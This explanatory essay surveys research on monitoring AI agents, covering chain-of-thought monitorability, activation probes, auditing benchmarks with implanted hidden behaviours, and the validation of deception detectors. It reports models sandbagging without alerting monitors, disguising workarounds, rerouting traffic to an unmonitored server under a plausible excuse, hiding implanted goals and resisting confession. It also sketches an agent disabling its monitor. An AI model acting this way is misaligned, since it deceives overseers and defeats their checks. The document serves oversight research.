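In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. That reassurance no longer applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

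The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's longer safety report, measured this by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done in a task, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions, so the reasoning still added information. But it added less than Sol's did, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty.

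Some of the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one set of health questions, an experimental change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the gap largely closed when the reasoning was long. When the reasoning was short, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this wording was necessarily deliberate.

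To measure directly how well models control their reasoning, OpenAI told them to follow a rule in it, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of text), Astra followed the rule in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

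This matters most for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI notes that actions alone can't conclusively show whether a model did badly on purpose or lacked the ability. An observer would then turn to the model's reasoning, but Astra could sandbag when OpenAI prompted it to without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging.

Most of the evidence of evasion, however, comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other evaluations. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

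More text can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitor missed 19 percent of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of cases nor the cause. The monitor was GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same family, and the institute suggests that such models may share blind spots. By contrast, a monitor with the full record missed almost nothing in one of OpenAI's own sabotage tests.

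A persuasive excuse is another possible cause. In one example from OpenAI, Astra followed hidden instructions to reroute requests to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted, isolated test. A monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions didn't flag it. An agent that wants to escape a monitor could similarly write, truthfully, "this process is slowing the job down".

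Incriminating text should therefore count for more than innocent text. If agents with bad intent mention wanting to be unmonitored in 40 percent of runs and other agents do so in 1 percent, a mention raises the earlier agent's probability of bad intent from 15 percent to 88 percent, while the absence of one lowers it to 10 percent. If agents with bad intent mention it in only 10 percent of runs, its absence lowers the probability only to 14 percent. As monitorability falls, a clean chain of thought comes to provide almost no evidence of good intent.

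OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitorability to keep declining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), its researchers found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also caution that such control doesn't prove deliberate deception, and that models with more of it weren't always better at evading monitors. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

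Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It makes the reasoning text more useful for predicting what a model will do, but the text helps in inferring intent only if it also reflects why the model acts.

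### Decoding an agent's picture of its task

Activations might reveal a false belief that the agent never writes down. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received the whole maze as text and had to reach a marked goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and varied in how many walls they had.

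The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the activations and a square's coordinates and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was right for about 70 percent of squares, and for 75.7 percent in 11-by-11 mazes, where a simpler linear probe was right for only 39.1 percent. The decoded map was blurred, but its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average.

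Arghal and colleagues next checked the agent's moves against its decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 percent were right on the map, which suggests that many failures came from a false picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the goal. An observer needs this kind of evidence to distinguish a mistake from a bad goal.

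There are reasons to be careful with that figure. About 87 percent of the moves were optimal in the real maze, a better fit than in the decoded one. A map that misplaces the goal by a square or two will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to explain.

The researchers also edited the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour would change. Editing a single layer at the positions the probe read had no effect. The agent's choices shifted only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. They therefore haven't established that the agent uses the information their probe can read.

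Decoding worked better for the next move than for a long plan. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 percent before it reasoned and 25 percent by chance. The best decoder got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases, although chance is about 0.1 percent.

The probe finds where the goal square is, but none of this shows what the agent wants, because an agent trying to avoid that square would need the same map. Arghal and colleagues could treat the square as the agent's aim because their prompt had told the agent to go there. In the monitor case, a similar probe might establish that the agent knew the monitor was on. That could rule out the possibility that the agent read the status backwards, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was in a hurry.

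### Whether activations help predict what an agent would do

An explanation of why an agent acted should help an observer predict what it would have done in a different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this standard to test tools that read activations. Their automated system, CHIVE, produces the test cases in four steps:

1. It runs a model on a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
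2. An investigating model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, CHIVE's explanation was that a function's parameter names had misled Google's model Gemma into a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. A language model wrote CHIVE's explanations, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as true and use only the measured effects of the edits.

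They then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. One tool answers questions about activations, another translates them into sentences, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, splits them into features that people can label. No predictor with a tool did better than one that only read the transcript. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

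The tools sometimes helped. For example, one indicated that Gemma was probably generating a random integer between the minimum and the maximum. Other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. In the monitor example, a tool might show that the agent was representing "slow job" and "monitoring process". Both would probably be active whether the agent was in a hurry or escaping the monitor, so the output wouldn't help the observer tell which motive it had.

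The null result applies to these tools and these predictors, so it doesn't show that activations contain no information about causes. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that a sophisticated act like fooling a grader might have a clearer internal representation. Developers also use the tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate. Finding that it did is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is a claim about a different situation. Karvonen and colleagues want people to treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until the tools do better on claims that researchers can check.

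The same data was more useful for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training had included no hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results.

### Finding behaviour that researchers have implanted

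Measuring how often an investigation finds a hidden aim requires cases where the answer is known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such cases, each a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

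An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 such attempts for every model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
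| The investigator supplies the start of the model's reply, for many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best methods don't use activations. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. In one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by pointing the investigator towards the topic. The investigator then confirmed the behaviour by asking questions, so the activations provided hypotheses, much as a chain of thought does.

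Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. For a model that hardcoded answers to programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions. The honesty tool hurt the investigation because it often led models to admit to misalignment they didn't have. The researchers could recognise those confessions as false because they knew what they had implanted, but someone investigating a real model might have believed them.

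Known answers also help estimate q, the chance that an investigation would expose a guilty model, which was introduced in the investigation of Kimi's shortcut. Among the hardest AuditBench models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2 percent. If the probability of a hidden behaviour starts at 50 percent, and an auditor with that success rate who never raises false alarms finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 44 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

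Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because narrow training leaves readable traces. They also know how their models behave but not the intent behind the behaviour. The model that favours Russia, for example, may be pursuing Russia's interests or may have a habit of writing that way.

### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

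To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such labels are largely missing for *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To apply the label, researchers must claim that the model believes its statement is false and that its goal in making the statement is to mislead someone. They can observe neither the belief nor the goal, and what they infer about one from the model's behaviour can depend on what they assume about the other.

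When Google's model Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said that it was Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. If the prompt had changed its belief, the answer was honest. A more theatrical prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility and has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini lied, but it added stage directions about its posture and expression. It seemed to treat the exchange as fiction, in which case it may not have meant to deceive anyone.

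Even an agent that is really trying to get a result through a false signal can be acting on reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing whether it changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical would help to tell which.

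Researchers could label examples as deceptive when the chain of thought openly states a plan to deceive. But a detector that does well on these examples might only be recognising text about deception, and could then miss a model that deceives without writing anything down. If researchers instead try to detect statements the model believes are false, they don't need to establish its goals, but they still need to establish its beliefs. Training a model to deceive also leaves its intent uncertain, because the training guarantees what the model says but not its reasons for saying it.

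Validation is still possible despite these difficulties. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in ways that should alter the model's beliefs and observing how the model responds, which is a form of the counterfactual test. An observer who hoped to replace behavioural experiments with a detector therefore still needs them to check whether the detector works.

### What each kind of evidence assumes, and how to test it

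| Evidence | What the observer has to assume |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The model needed to write out its reasons for this act, and the reasons it wrote are the ones that moved it |
| Information decoded by a probe | The model uses what the probe reads, and it means the same thing in new situations |
| Descriptions of activations in words | The description is accurate, and the concept it names caused the act |
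| Success on models with implanted behaviour | Aims that arise by themselves are about as easy to find as implanted ones |

Researchers could test the first three assumptions with agents that behave identically in one situation and differently in another. For example, they could train some agents to switch the monitor off only when doing so saves time, and others to switch it off even when it doesn't. A third group could switch it off only because their records wrongly list it as a stray process. Investigators would see only runs in which the monitor slows the job. They would then have to predict what each agent does when the job takes 6 minutes with or without the monitor, and what it does after someone corrects the records.

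Investigators who saw only the actions should do no better than chance, because the actions are the same. If those who also read the chains of thought or activations did better, that evidence would add information about intent. The labels would come from what the agents do in the other situations, so nobody would have to decide beforehand what an agent believes or wants. The test should include agents trained to conceal their reasons, and it should cover several training methods, since AuditBench's results differed so much between methods.

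Researchers should then edit the internal state that supposedly represents being unmonitored. If that state is the reason for the act, removing it should stop the agents that want to escape the monitor and leave those in a hurry unaffected. Even if researchers found the quantity that the network compares before it acts, and saw that it always picks the option with the larger number, they would still have to make an assumption about the planner, namely that the number measures what the agent wants and not what it wants to avoid.
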